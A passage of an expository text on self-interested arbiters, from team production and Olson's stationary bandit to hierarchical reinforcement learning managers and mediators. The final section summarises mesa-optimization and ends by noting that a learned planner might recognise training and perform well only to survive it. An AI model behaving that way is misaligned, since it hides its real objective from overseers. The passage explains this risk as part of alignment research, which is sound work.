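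These contracts avoid creating a manager who wants the team to fail, but they have weaknesses. After a failure and before the draw, all the members would prefer to cancel the lottery. Rasmusen suggests drawing lots immediately, or even before anyone knows the output, because once the members know the result of the draw, those who benefit will oppose any change. He acknowledges that his model leaves out bad luck in production. If output sometimes fell short despite everyone's effort, the massacre would regularly ruin nearly the whole team, and its advantage over the scapegoat might disappear.

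A team that stays together may not need a budget breaker. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) observes that economic theory offers both repeated play and budget breaking as solutions when hidden effort is the only problem. Suppose two members share output equally and each make an effort of 1, but both switch permanently to an effort of 1/2 if either ever shirks. A member who shirks gains 0.125 at once and then loses 0.125 in every later period. Cooperation lasts if the members give the next period at least half the weight of the present one. With these costs, the same threshold applies to a team of any size. But members must be able to see the output accurately, and there must be no known final period.

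### Bosses and kings in the laboratory

*Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011) reports laboratory experiments on how people behave when one of them has power over what the others have produced. In these one-period games, some groups had a powerful member who moved after the others. This member was either a boss, who could respond to what the others had done, or a king, who could also take what they had left in the group's fund.

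Suppose four people, one of them the king, have \$10 each, and money in a shared fund triples before they divide it equally. If the other three put in everything, the fund grows to \$90. A king who leaves it alone ends with \$32.50, his own \$10 plus a \$22.50 share. If he can take the original \$30 for himself before it triples, he ends with \$40, the others have nothing, and the group's total falls from \$100 to \$40. The others may therefore contribute nothing if they expect a selfish king, just as a team member stops working when she expects sabotage.

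Cox, Ostrom and colleagues (2012), in *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, compared three pairs of games, one with equal members, one with a boss and one with a king. In one game of each pair, members started with private money and could contribute to a fund. In the other, the money started in the fund and they could take it out. The possible final payoffs were the same in both. With equal members, the two versions were about equally efficient. With a boss or a king, efficiency was significantly lower when the money started in the fund.

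Players who cared only about money, or who gave a fixed weight to other people's payoffs, should have behaved the same way in both versions. Cox and colleagues can explain the difference by assuming that people reciprocate, meaning that they respond to how generous others have been as well as to the final payoffs. This suggests that a powerful arbiter's effect on a team depends partly on whether members see themselves as contributing their own property or taking from a common pool.

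The games test budget breaking only indirectly. The bosses and kings did not enforce a production target, and nobody could write a side contract. Each game lasted one period, so a powerful player had no reputation to protect. The experiments do show that theories based only on final payoffs can miss something important about unequal power.

### When the residual aligns the arbiter with the team

The effect of a residual claim depends on whether it grows or shrinks when output falls. The arbiter's residual is

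$$R(x)=x-\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)$$

If pay depends only on output, efficient effort requires every member to lose about $\varepsilon$ when output falls by $\varepsilon$. The arbiter's residual must then rise by about $(n-1)\varepsilon$. In a team of ten, each dollar of lost output costs every member a dollar and gives the arbiter nine, so the pay scheme that motivates the members also gives the arbiter a reason to want them to fail.

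A team could limit the members' combined pay for each extra dollar of output to one dollar, so that the arbiter never gains when output falls. But if each of two members receives a fixed share of the output, they do best within that limit by taking half each. This brings back the effort of 1/2 and the net gain of 0.75, so an outsider who sees only output adds nothing to an equal partnership.

Alchian and Demsetz's monitor avoids this conflict because she has information about individual effort. She can base each member's wage on that member's effort, and any output the team loses then comes out of her own residual. Her interests still differ from the members' over their pay. If only she can see their effort, she can let both members work, accuse one of shirking and keep that member's wage of 0.5. Concern for her reputation may prevent this if the team continues. Holmstrom's 1999 paper also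 emphasizes the right to leave, which limits how far a firm can exploit its workers and is one reason he does not expect a single firm to own everything.

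## Rulers who maximize their own revenue

If we treat a society as a composite agent, its arbiter is the ruler, who decides what share of income people give up and how much of that money goes to roads, courts and defence. He is also the residual claimant, because he keeps the money left over. Few people in history chose the ruler who taxed them, though a team may be able to choose its monitor. The economist Mancur Olson asked how subjects fare under a ruler who cares only about what he keeps.

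### The bandit who stays

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, traces his argument to a book about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed his subjects heavily, but he also defeated a large band of roving bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to them. Olson wondered why people would prefer a thief who stayed to thieves who moved on.

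A roving bandit takes whatever he can find, so people who expect raids produce little, and there is soon little to steal. A stationary bandit who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to produce it. He also gains from preventing murder and from paying for anything that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson argues that governments of large populations normally began with such bandits, and that no one has found a large society that obtained peace through an agreement among its members.

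Olson compares this with the view of a villager in southern Italy, who defended monarchy by saying that a king owns the country and will repair it as a homeowner repairs bad wiring. Olson accepts that a king wants the country to be productive. But a king is like the owner of all the country's wealth, including its people's labour, and he will charge a monopoly price for its use.

### The ruler's tax and spending

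McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a model. Let $Y(G)$ be what a society could produce with an amount $G$ of public goods, such as roads and law enforcement, if taxes did not discourage work. A tax at rate $t$ reduces output to a fraction $r(t)$ of that. The ruler collects $t\,r(t)\,Y(G)$, pays for the public goods and keeps the rest, so he solves

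$$\max_{t,\,G}\ t\,r(t)\,Y(G)-G$$

The ruler can choose the tax rate first, because the rate that maximizes $t\,r(t)$ is the same for any amount of public goods. He then adds public goods until the last unit brings in just enough tax to pay for itself, which happens when $t\,r(t)\,Y'(G)=1$.

Suppose $r(t)=1-t$ and $Y(G)=2\sqrt{G}$. The ruler's best tax rate is 1/2, so he collects a quarter of what the society could produce without taxes. He spends 1/16 on public goods, output is 1/4, and revenue is 1/8. After paying for the public goods, he keeps 1/16, and his subjects keep 1/8.

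A benevolent government limited to the same kind of tax would collect only what it needed for public goods. It would set a rate of 1/4 and supply 9/64, more than twice what the ruler supplies.

| | Tax rate | Public goods | Output | Subjects keep | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit who takes everything | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue-maximizing ruler | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
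| Benevolent government | 1/4 | 9/64 | 9/16 | 27/64 | 0 |

The bandit gets nothing because people expect him. His first raid might be profitable if it were a surprise.

Both governments would do better with a fixed charge that did not depend on earnings, since it would not discourage work. Either would then supply public goods of 1, output would be 2, and the net gain would be 1. The self-interested ruler would keep all of it, as does the broker who knows both traders' values. A ruler would have to know what each subject could earn to set such charges. With an income tax, the net gain is 27/64 under the benevolent government and 12/64 under the self-interested ruler, so using an income tax reduces the net gain by 37/64 and the ruler's self-interest reduces it by a further 15/64.

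Under Olson's reciprocal rule, a ruler who takes a third of any increase in income stops adding public goods when the last dollar spent raises income by three dollars. The ruler in the example takes half, so he stops when the last dollar raises income by two. The benevolent government also stops at a return of two dollars, but it does so because each extra dollar of public goods costs society another dollar in discouraged work. The ruler reaches that return at a lower level of spending because his higher tax has already reduced what public goods can add to income.

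High public investment is nevertheless poor evidence that a ruler is benevolent. McGuire (2015), in *Invesment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, shows that a selfish autocrat may invest more than a benevolent ruler when people in the model can choose how much to work. The autocrat's heavy taxes can shrink the tax base so much that the autocrat builds more public capital to recover some of the loss.

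### Rulers who also earn a living

A ruling group that earns part of the society's income suffers more from high taxes than a king who lives entirely on revenue. McGuire (2001), in *Failures in Governance*, writes the group's total share of output, if it earns a fraction $F$ of market income and can pay the tax revenue to itself, as

$$S=F+(1-F)\,t$$

In the example, a group that earns a fifth of all income chooses a tax rate of 3/8, spends two-thirds of the revenue on public goods and keeps the rest. A group that earns a third of all income chooses a rate of 1/4 and spends all the revenue on public goods. It therefore treats everyone as the benevolent government would, although it cares only about itself. McGuire and Olson call such a group a "super-encompassing" interest. The same reasoning applies with other functions, but the threshold may not be one-third.

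A small interest group has the opposite incentive. Olson notes that a typical American lobby represents less than 1 percent of the country's earning capacity. By the reciprocal rule, it has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society about a hundred times what the lobby's members gain.

Even a large ruling group behaves well only if it must tax itself at the same rate as others and share public goods with them. McGuire considers a government that represents one part of the country perfectly but can tax another part separately, as a colony. This government sets the colony's tax at the rate that raises the most revenue and invests there only as much as an autocrat would. An arbiter can therefore be benevolent towards some components and self-interested towards the rest.

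Giving the exploited region its own elected government may not help. In *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire 2001), a local democracy under an autocrat chooses to do nothing. Suppose the ruler in the example taxes at 1/2 and a local council adds one percentage point. The council raises 0.0025 and spends it on public goods, which increases output by 0.005. But the extra tax reduces output by the same amount, so people have paid 0.0025 for no gain. They need a lower tax, but the council cannot reduce the ruler's rate.

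### Rivals, tax collectors and constitutions

Real rulers are rarely as unconstrained as they are in this model. In his 1981 theory of the state, the economic historian Douglass North described a ruler who trades protection for revenue under two constraints. The first is competition from rivals, at home or abroad, who could offer the subjects better terms. A ruler has to treat a group gently if it could easily change sides, but can take the most from a group with nowhere to go. The second is the cost of measuring and collecting taxes, work that the ruler has to leave to agents with their own interests.

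A ruler can prefer an inefficient economy because taxes cost money to collect. Suppose a tax on all wool merchants would raise 100 but cost 40 to collect. If one guild offers 70 for the exclusive right to trade wool, the ruler makes 10 more by selling the monopoly, even if the trade then shrinks by half. North used this kind of reasoning to explain why unproductive property rights have lasted for much of history.

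In a book published in 1980, Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked what constitutional limits citizens would place on the power to tax if they expected any government to collect as much as it could. They called this revenue-maximizing ruler Leviathan. People who expect Leviathan may want to leave some activities untaxed so that they can switch to them to avoid tax. Economists usually recommend instead taxing as many activities as possible, because a broad tax can raise a given sum at a low rate with little distortion. But Leviathan does not aim at a given sum, so a broad tax mainly lets it take more.

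A limit on the tax rate helps the subjects in the example. The limit that leaves them the most is 1/4. The ruler then charges 1/4 and spends half of the revenue on public goods, and his subjects keep 27/128. That is more than the 1/8 they keep without a limit, but half of what the benevolent government would leave them. To get the rest, they would also have to control how the ruler spends the money. Brennan and Buchanan suggested reserving a tax for a related purpose, such as a fuel tax for roads, so that the government collects more if it provides the service.

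A cap can also be too low. At 5 percent, the ruler gains so little from higher output that he provides almost no public goods, and his subjects keep about 0.086, less than with no cap. *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States* (Acemoglu, 2005) addresses this conflict between the case for limited government and the experience of countries whose states are too weak to tax, regulate or withstand challengers. In Acemoglu's account, a ruler who expects little future revenue has little reason to invest in the economy.

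### Why subjects do not buy a better policy

The ruler's policy leaves surplus unrealized, so both sides could gain from changing it. Suppose the subjects have a store of grain and offer the ruler 1/8 from it to tax at 1/4 and spend all the revenue on public goods. He would have 1/8 instead of 1/16. They would keep 27/64 from production, or 19/64 after the payment, compared with 8/64 now. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will make such a deal.

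In a 2003 paper, Daron Acemoglu explained why this reasoning often fails in politics. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between the ruler and his subjects. If the subjects hand over the grain first, he can take it and still tax them at 1/2. If they promise to pay later, they will be tempted to refuse unless he keeps enough power to punish them, and he could use that power to break his own promise. The payment also must not discourage work. If he collected it through the income tax, no rate below 1/2 could bring him the 1/16 he already gets.

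Other inefficient policies serve purposes besides revenue. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 13 and 14*, gives three reasons why an elite might impose a harmful tax on middle-class producers. The elite may want the producers' money, it may want them to hire fewer workers so that wages stay low for its own businesses, or it may want to keep them too poor to compete for power.

The desire to hold power can make a ruler neglect even investments that would pay for themselves. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 1999) models a ruler whose public investment makes the economy more productive but also strengthens people outside the ruling group. For example, a road might raise the ruler's net revenue from 10 to 11 while lowering his chance of staying in power from 90 to 80 percent. His expected revenue would fall from 9 to 8.8, so he would not build it. Robinson expects such underinvestment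 where power is especially valuable and natural resources are plentiful, since a ruler with an oil field depends less on what his subjects can earn.

Another objection is that some rulers do not want revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) suggests that Stalin and Mao may have been maximizing personal power or something more idiosyncratic. It adds that a bandit who stays has more to lose than one who leaves, and so may resist a freer and richer society more fiercely. Wilke's *The Investment Theory of Wars* adds war to the model as a political option and finds that McGuire and Olson's results hold only under certain circumstances. Olson attributes most of the harm autocrats do to society to their desire for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who spends his revenue on conquest still wants as much of it as possible, so his taxes need not change,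 but his wars may destroy output that the model assumes is safe.

### When anarchy is better

Olson assumes that competing thieves leave people with almost nothing, so that any settled ruler is an improvement. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) argue that a ruler who taxes for his own ends can leave both output and people's welfare lower than under organized banditry or anarchy.

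An adaptation of the example shows that the disagreement depends on how much bandits would steal without a ruler. Suppose potential production is 1 without a ruler, and bandits steal a fifth of whatever people produce. If theft discourages work as much as a tax does, output is 0.8 and people keep 0.64. Now a ruler drives the bandits out, which raises potential production by a quarter, and taxes output at 1/2. Output falls to 0.625 and people keep about 0.31. They are worse off despite his protection because he takes far more than the bandits did. To make them better off than they were, he would have to raise potential production by more than 156 percent. If the bandits had been stealing three-fifths, people would have kept only 0.16, and the same ruler would have nearly doubled that.

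The answer therefore depends on how much disorganized thieves can find and carry away. Poor farmers who can hide their grain may be safer from bandits than from a tax collector with a list of fields. Moselle and Polak note that a predatory state chooses public goods that increase its revenue, which may not be the ones that help its subjects. A census, for instance, could make taxes easier to collect without making anyone more productive.

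Moselle and Polak also find that a weak state, still in transition from banditry, can reduce output and welfare, and that a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad. They suggest that poverty may cause statelessness rather than result from it, since a poor region may offer too little revenue to attract a ruler. They reach similar conclusions about a long-lived king whose taxes people can anticipate, so their pessimism does not depend on the ruler being short-sighted.

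### Short reigns and broken promises

A ruler who may soon lose power can gain more by seizing property than by taxing it. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in taxes, a ruler who expects to stay for ten years would collect only 50 in taxes, but he gets 100 by seizing the mill. He has the same reason to repudiate his debts and debase the currency. Olson concludes that an autocrat with no interest in the future becomes a roving bandit again, so subjects have good reason to want their king to live long. Hereditary succession may benefit them too, even though a king's son is very unlikely to be the most capable successor, because a king who cares about his heirs takes a longer view.

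Suppose the ruler in the main example promises a tax of 1/2 but can seize the whole harvest once his subjects have produced it. Doing so would bring him an extra 1/8 this year. If nobody ever produced for him again, it would cost him 1/16 in every later year. Let $\delta$ be his discount factor, which depends on both his patience and his chance of still being in power. He keeps his promise if

$$\frac18\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac1{16}$$

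which requires $\delta$ to be at least 2/3.

A slightly less secure ruler can still avoid a collapse by leaving less for himself to steal from his subjects. With $\delta=0.6$, the best policy his subjects would believe is to tax at 0.55 and cut public goods to about 0.051. They then keep about 0.091 instead of 0.125, and he nets slightly less than he would if they trusted him to tax at 1/2, so he would gain from a court that could hold him to that rate. But an autocrat can by definition overrule any judge, so, as Olson observes, his promises are never completely credible.

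This weakness made borrowing expensive for early modern kings. *No taxation without administration* describes a Europe of "rich elites and broke princes", in which the Crown paid ruinous interest while estates and urban elites borrowed cheaply in their own names, sometimes to lend the money to the Crown at a profit. Olson cites Bourbon France as an autocracy that collected all the taxes it could. Both accounts can be true if the need for the wealthy to cooperate limited a king's revenue more than the risk that higher taxes would discourage work.

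North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England solved the problem with the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89. Parliament gained control over taxation and judges became more independent, so lenders no longer had to rely on the king's word. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent by 1739. But the fall in interest rates is weak evidence for their argument because it took so long. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution, which suggests that lenders responded to wars and the government's record at least as much as to the new rules.

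Someone must also be willing and able to punish a ruler who breaks such rules. Olson attributes England's settlement to a stalemate after the civil wars. No faction could defeat all the others, and their supporters lived too close together to divide the country into small autocracies. Each leader's best remaining option was a parliament that included every faction, with independent judges to protect him from the other leaders.

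In 2008, Roger Myerson gave a different reason for an autocrat to accept limits. A leader who wants a throne has to promise rewards to the people who fight for him, and once he has won he is tempted to withhold them. If each supporter learns only about his own treatment, the leader can cheat them one at a time. A court where supporters meet and can jointly bring him down makes his promises believable, so he can recruit more supporters. In Myerson's model, this protects only the ruler's supporters, and the subjects may face a stronger ruler.

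### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Researchers can study how bandits decide whether to settle by looking at modern armed groups. In his summary *On the origin of states* (2015), Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra describes surveys he organized that reconstructed the history of armed groups in 380 war-torn areas of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He used changes in the world prices of coltan, an ore used in electronics that is bulky and hard to hide, and gold, which is easy to conceal.

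Armed groups that want revenue should settle where they can tax most easily. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020) found in *On the Origins of the State* that when demand for coltan rose, armed groups set up illegal customs posts at coltan mines and provided protection there. When demand for gold rose, they settled in the villages where miners spent their income and introduced taxes, mining permits and administrations.

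This pattern fits the tax-base part of the model. If people can hide income so easily that output falls according to $r(t)=1-4t$, a ruler can collect at most 1/16 of potential output instead of 1/4, and holding the place may not be worth the cost. Gold miners could hide what they dug up but not what they spent, so armed groups taxed the spending.

Sánchez de la Sierra also found that a stationary bandit, whether from a militia or the Congolese army, increased villagers' welfare. This supports Olson against Moselle and Polak in a region where the alternative was frequent violence. But the price changes are better evidence of why groups settled than of how they affected villagers, because a higher mineral price also raises local incomes directly.

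*On the Ends of the State*, a later study by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, examines what happens when a stationary bandit loses his future revenue. In 2009, an international military operation permanently stopped rebels from taxing certain villages that they had been administering and protecting. The study reports that the rebels then began violently robbing those villages. A later version of it, Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues' *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, describes the attacks as an unintended effect of the state's attempt to take over taxation.

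The rebels behaved as the condition on $\delta$ predicts when future taxes disappear, although they might also have attacked in revenge. Where the government negotiated with rebels instead, the study found no such increase in plunder. This supports the time-horizon explanation but does not rule out revenge, because rebels who had struck a deal also had less to avenge. Negotiation, however, damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form, presumably because they hoped for a deal too.

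### Gangs in Medellín

Criminal gangs in Medellín, Colombia, settle disputes and provide security in many neighbourhoods, even though the Colombian state is strong enough to police them. If gangs only filled gaps left by the government, they should rule less where the government does more. Blattman, Duncan and colleagues tested this idea in *Gang rule* (2024), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

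Blattman and colleagues draw their main evidence from a 1987 change to the city's internal borders, which left some blocks closer to state security services than similar blocks nearby. Three decades later, they found, gangs provided more governance in the blocks closer to the state, mainly in neighbourhoods where drug sales could be most profitable. An earlier version of the study also reports a field experiment in which the city intensified its own governance in selected neighbourhoods for two years, but gang rule did not decrease.

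Gang leaders told the researchers that they ruled to protect their drug income from the police. The police have fewer reasons to visit an orderly neighbourhood, and loyal residents are less likely to inform on dealers. Olson's bandit provides public goods because they raise the income he taxes, whereas a gang may provide them even where residents have little worth taxing. Residents benefit only as long as their loyalty helps the drug trade. If a gang found a cheaper way to keep the police out, such as bribery, then under McGuire and Olson's model residents would have no reason to expect the services to continue.

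### Do divided governments take less?

Brennan and Buchanan argued that competition among local governments could replace constitutional limits. If people and businesses can move to a town with lower taxes, no town can charge the monopoly rate. The total size of government should then be smaller in countries where local governments do more of the taxing and spending. Economists call this prediction the Leviathan hypothesis.

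Wallace Oates tested the hypothesis in 1985 with data on 43 countries and 48 American states, and found no clear relationship between centralization and the size of government. In 2003 Jonathan Rodden followed countries over time and separated two kinds of decentralization. Government was smaller where local authorities had wide powers to set their own taxes, as the hypothesis predicts. It grew faster where they depended on grants from the centre, since authorities that spend other people's taxes have no reason to compete for taxpayers. Oates's measures of centralization could not fully separate these two cases, which may be why he found no clear relationship.

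Neither study randomly assigned decentralization, and countries whose voters want small government may also prefer local taxes. Government size is also an imperfect sign of what an arbiter wants. In the worked example, the benevolent government collects 9/64 and the revenue-maximizing ruler collects 8/64, because the ruler's high taxes and scarce public goods leave him less to tax. His self-interest shows in that he takes twice as large a share of output and spends little of it on his subjects.

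## Manager modules in reinforcement learning

The designer of a learning program has to write down its objective, whereas nobody can look up what a warlord or gang leader is trying to maximize. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to get more of them. What it learns to pursue therefore depends on which events the designer chose to reward.

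Learning is slow when a reward comes only after hundreds of correct moves. Hierarchical reinforcement learning deals with this by dividing the program into a manager, which sets subgoals, and workers, which are rewarded for reaching them. The manager is an arbiter because it decides what the workers do. We can compare what it learns to maximize with the reward for the task itself.

### Workers that only obey

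Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), taught a program to find a goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and gave every region its own manager. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west into the next region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. Only the lowest level moved through the maze.

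A manager rewards its subordinate for carrying out an order, even if the order does not serve the overall task. If the manager orders a move east when the goal is to the north, the subordinate gets a reward for going east and nothing for going north and finding the goal. Dayan and Hinton call this principle reward hiding. Reward hiding lets the lower levels become skilled at moving around while the managers above them are still giving bad orders. Under a second principle, information hiding, a subordinate does not know what order its own manager is trying to fulfil, and higher managers do not see how the lower levels carried out their orders.

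The top manager learns to find the shortest path to the goal, so it maximizes the task reward. Each manager below it learns to satisfy the manager above. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, this system at first learned more slowly than an ordinary program because it wasted many moves that followed no manager's orders. Later it learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton made little effort to tune either program, so the comparison is rough. Their system also kept making some poor moves. At one square it usually went north when south was better, because of how they had divided the maze.

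Workers have information that their manager lacks, but unlike in Myerson's auction, this gives the manager no reason to leave gains unrealized. The manager can observe whether a worker reached the subgoal without relying on the worker's report. It also loses nothing by giving rewards, which are only numbers used in training, and the worker cannot refuse an order. If such a system wastes effort for long, the likely causes are that the manager has the wrong objective or that the subgoals fit the task badly.

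### FeUdal Networks and HIRO

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks that played video games. Their manager learns its own internal description of the game and sets a direction in which that description should change over the next ten steps. The worker chooses the actual moves. The manager's training maximizes the game's rewards alone, counting later rewards for less. The worker's training maximizes

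$$R+\alpha R^{I}$$

where $R$ is the total reward from the game, $R^{I}$ is the total reward for following the manager's directions, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of obedience. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's workers, this one also has a direct interest in the task.

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the manager and worker modules separately because training them as one network would have left the manager's directions with no particular meaning. They also designed the network so that these directions always influenced the worker. The system learned recognizable waypoints in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are rare.

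The manager's behaviour can still differ from what would maximise the task reward. The system occasionally replaces the manager's direction with a random one to encourage exploration. The two modules may also discount the future differently. Suppose the game offers either a reward of 1 in ten steps or a reward of 3 in a hundred. A manager with a discount factor of 0.99 per step values these at about 0.90 and 1.10, so it aims for the larger reward. A worker with a factor of 0.95 values them at about 0.60 and 0.02, so it will take the nearby reward unless the reward for following the manager's direction makes up the difference.

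*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a system called HIRO, in which the manager sets a new goal after a fixed number of steps. The goal $g_t$ is a desired change in the state $s_t$, such as a robot's position, and the worker's reward is

$$-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert$$

so the worker does better the closer it gets to the target. As *SHIRO* (2022) explains, the manager's training uses the reward from the environment and the worker's uses only this distance. HIRO therefore returns to Dayan and Hinton's practice of hiding the task reward from the worker.

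*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) lists two main differences between the systems. HIRO's manager describes its goals in terms of the original state instead of an abstract version, and HIRO can learn from experience gathered with earlier versions of its modules. Old experience can mislead the manager, because an order that once sent the worker to a door may now send it somewhere else, so HIRO replaces the old order in its records with one that would make the current worker behave as the earlier one did.

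The distance reward can fit the task badly. If the target is just behind a wall and the worker doesn't have time to go around, it earns more by walking up to the wall and staying there. But the manager's reward comes from the environment, so the manager can learn to send the worker to the end of the wall first, and this kind of waste should shrink with training.

HIRO's successors have mostly kept its division of rewards and tried to improve the learning. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that relabelling old orders still lets errors build up, because the current worker would not pass through the same states as the earlier one. Its method uses a learned model of the environment to simulate where the current worker would go. *SHIRO* builds on HIRO with "soft" reinforcement learning, a family of methods that also reward varied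 choices. Designers now also build managers from language models, which give orders in words.

### A manager with an exploration bonus

A manager that earns a bonus for exploring no longer maximizes the task reward alone. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(R_t+\beta B_t)\Big]$$

where $R_t$ is the task reward at step $t$, $B_t$ is the bonus, $\beta$ is the weight on the bonus and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave their manager no such bonus. They noted, however, that bonuses for reaching rarely visited states had greatly improved other programs' results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that designers could add them to FeUdal Networks.

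Suppose a warehouse robot has a manager and a worker, and every errand takes ten steps. A delivery earns a task reward of 1. The manager also receives a bonus of $3/\sqrt{n}$ the $n$th time it sends the worker to look at a particular storeroom. Without discounting, the manager gains more from a visit than from a delivery until the ninth visit, when the bonus falls to 1, so it sends the worker there eight times.

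The first visit may be worthwhile for the task. If there is a 10 percent chance that the storeroom contains a shortcut that would allow 20 extra deliveries, looking inside gains two deliveries on average and takes the time of one. But a single look shows whether the shortcut is there, and the other seven visits waste 70 steps in which the worker could have made seven deliveries.

The worker's training does not prevent this, because the worker earns its full reward for reaching the storeroom. The manager receives about 13.1 in bonuses, compared with the 8 it would have earned from deliveries. Neither module ends up with less reward, so the whole loss falls on the warehouse's owner. Giving the manager more information about the worker would not help. Its problem resembles that of the headquarters manager who cannot charge for the engineers and sends them to the division whose product launch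 benefits her.

In this example the loss is limited because the bonus shrinks with each visit. A bonus for observations the program cannot predict might never shrink. If the storeroom had a randomly flickering screen, the manager could keep sending the worker to watch it. A designer can prevent this by phasing out the bonus during training.

### Mediators that agents can refuse

Workers in these systems have to obey the manager, but *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trains an arbiter, called a mediator, that agents can refuse. The mediator acts on behalf of any agent that commits to it, while the others act for themselves. Each agent learns to maximize its own reward, and the mediator learns to maximize the total reward of the agents that have committed.

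In a prisoner's dilemma, two agents both do better if they cooperate than if they defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both agents in the experiment learned to defect when they had no mediator. When they could let a mediator act for them, they committed to doing so about 96 percent of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate for both agents if both had committed, and to defect for an agent that had committed alone.

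Maximizing the total payoff can also drive agents away. Ivanov and colleagues tested a version of the game in which the second agent can sacrifice its own payoff, leaving it with 0 and the first agent with 5. This outcome has the largest total, so an unconstrained mediator usually chose it when both agents committed. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, and it learned not to commit.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added a constraint that committing must give each agent at least as much reward as refusing. They call this incentive compatibility, although it works as a participation constraint. Another constraint prevents agents from gaining by staying out. Suppose three agents can each put one unit into a fund that doubles before they divide it equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If a mediator contributes for only two, they gain 1/3 each and the outsider gains 4/3, so the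 third agent prefers to stay out. The mediator can discourage this by contributing only three-quarters of the time when one agent is missing, which lowers the outsider's average gain to 1. After training, the mediator contributed 77 percent of the time in this case.

In groups of 10 and 25 agents, the constrained mediator achieved more than 80 percent of the possible gain, while the unconstrained one achieved less than 2 percent.

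When the mediator chooses an action for agent $i$, its training in effect maximizes

$$\sum_{j\in C} r_j+\lambda_i r_i-\sum_{j\notin C}\lambda_j r_j$$

where $C$ is the group of agents that have committed and $r_j$ is the reward of agent $j$. The weight $\lambda_i$ rises when agent $i$ would do better by refusing and falls when committing already pays.

Ivanov and colleagues trained only benevolent mediators. If the mediator's own reward replaced the welfare term $\sum_{j\in C} r_j$, the constraints would remain, but the agents' welfare would affect the mediator's objective only through those constraints. Once an agent got more reward by committing than by refusing, training would push its multiplier $\lambda_i$ towards zero, and the mediator would stop taking that agent's reward into account.

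Suppose the mediator in the sacrifice game belongs to a company that earns 1 whenever both agents defect, as a fuel seller might if two delivery firms failed to coordinate their routes. The mediator would make both defect, and each agent would receive 1, the same as it could get alone.

| Mediator's objective when both agents commit | First agent | Second agent | Agents' total |
|---|---|---|---|
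| Largest total, no constraints | 5 | 0, so it refuses | 5, but only if it commits |
| Largest total, with constraints | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Owner's fuel sales, with constraints | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The constrained benevolent mediator gets its total of 4.5 by alternating equally between cooperation and sacrifice. The one Ivanov and colleagues trained came close, at about 4.35, and both agents committed at least 98 percent of the time. But the fuel seller's mediator could also get nearly every agent to commit by cooperating one time in a hundred, which would raise each agent's payoff slightly above 1. Ivanov and colleagues suggest using the rate of commitment as a general measure of cooperation, but with a self-interested mediator, that rate could be close to 100 percent even when the agents hardly cooperate.

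If the fuel seller could also charge fees and pay compensation, it would choose the sacrifice. It could charge the first agent 4, pay the second 1 and keep 3, which is more than it earns from fuel. The agents would still have only 1 each, but the total would be as large as possible, as it is under a fully informed broker.

A mediator can also benefit from making agents commit for longer. In a ten-round version of the fund game with three agents, the constrained benevolent mediator achieved 48 percent of the possible reward when agents could leave after any round and 99 percent when they committed for the whole game. When agents commit for the whole game, committing only has to benefit them on average over the ten rounds. A self-interested mediator could use the same freedom to impose bad rounds on agents that could no longer leave.

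### Planners that nobody designed

A network may also develop a planner that its designers did not build. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes. For example, an agent that builds houses might create a part whose only goal is to build stairs. The part should build stairs that suit the house, but giving it the whole goal would put a second house-builder inside the first. The part might also do better by convincing the rest of the agent that its stairs were good than by building good ones.

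Demski and Garrabrant think designers may be able to solve this for parts they create deliberately. They worry more about parts that arise through search. Training searches many possible programs for one that scores well, and on a hard enough problem the best program may itself search for good plans. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls the training process a base optimizer and the planner it finds a mesa-optimizer.

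Training favours the planner because its plans score well in the situations that occur during training. The planner's objective must be useful in those situations, but it need not match the training objective. It will probably be easier to pursue, since a planner that had to repeat the whole original search would save no work. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a process aimed at getting pizza might produce a planner whose objective is kneading dough. The two objectives can lead to different behaviour in new situations. A very capable planner might recognize that it was in training and score well only to survive it.

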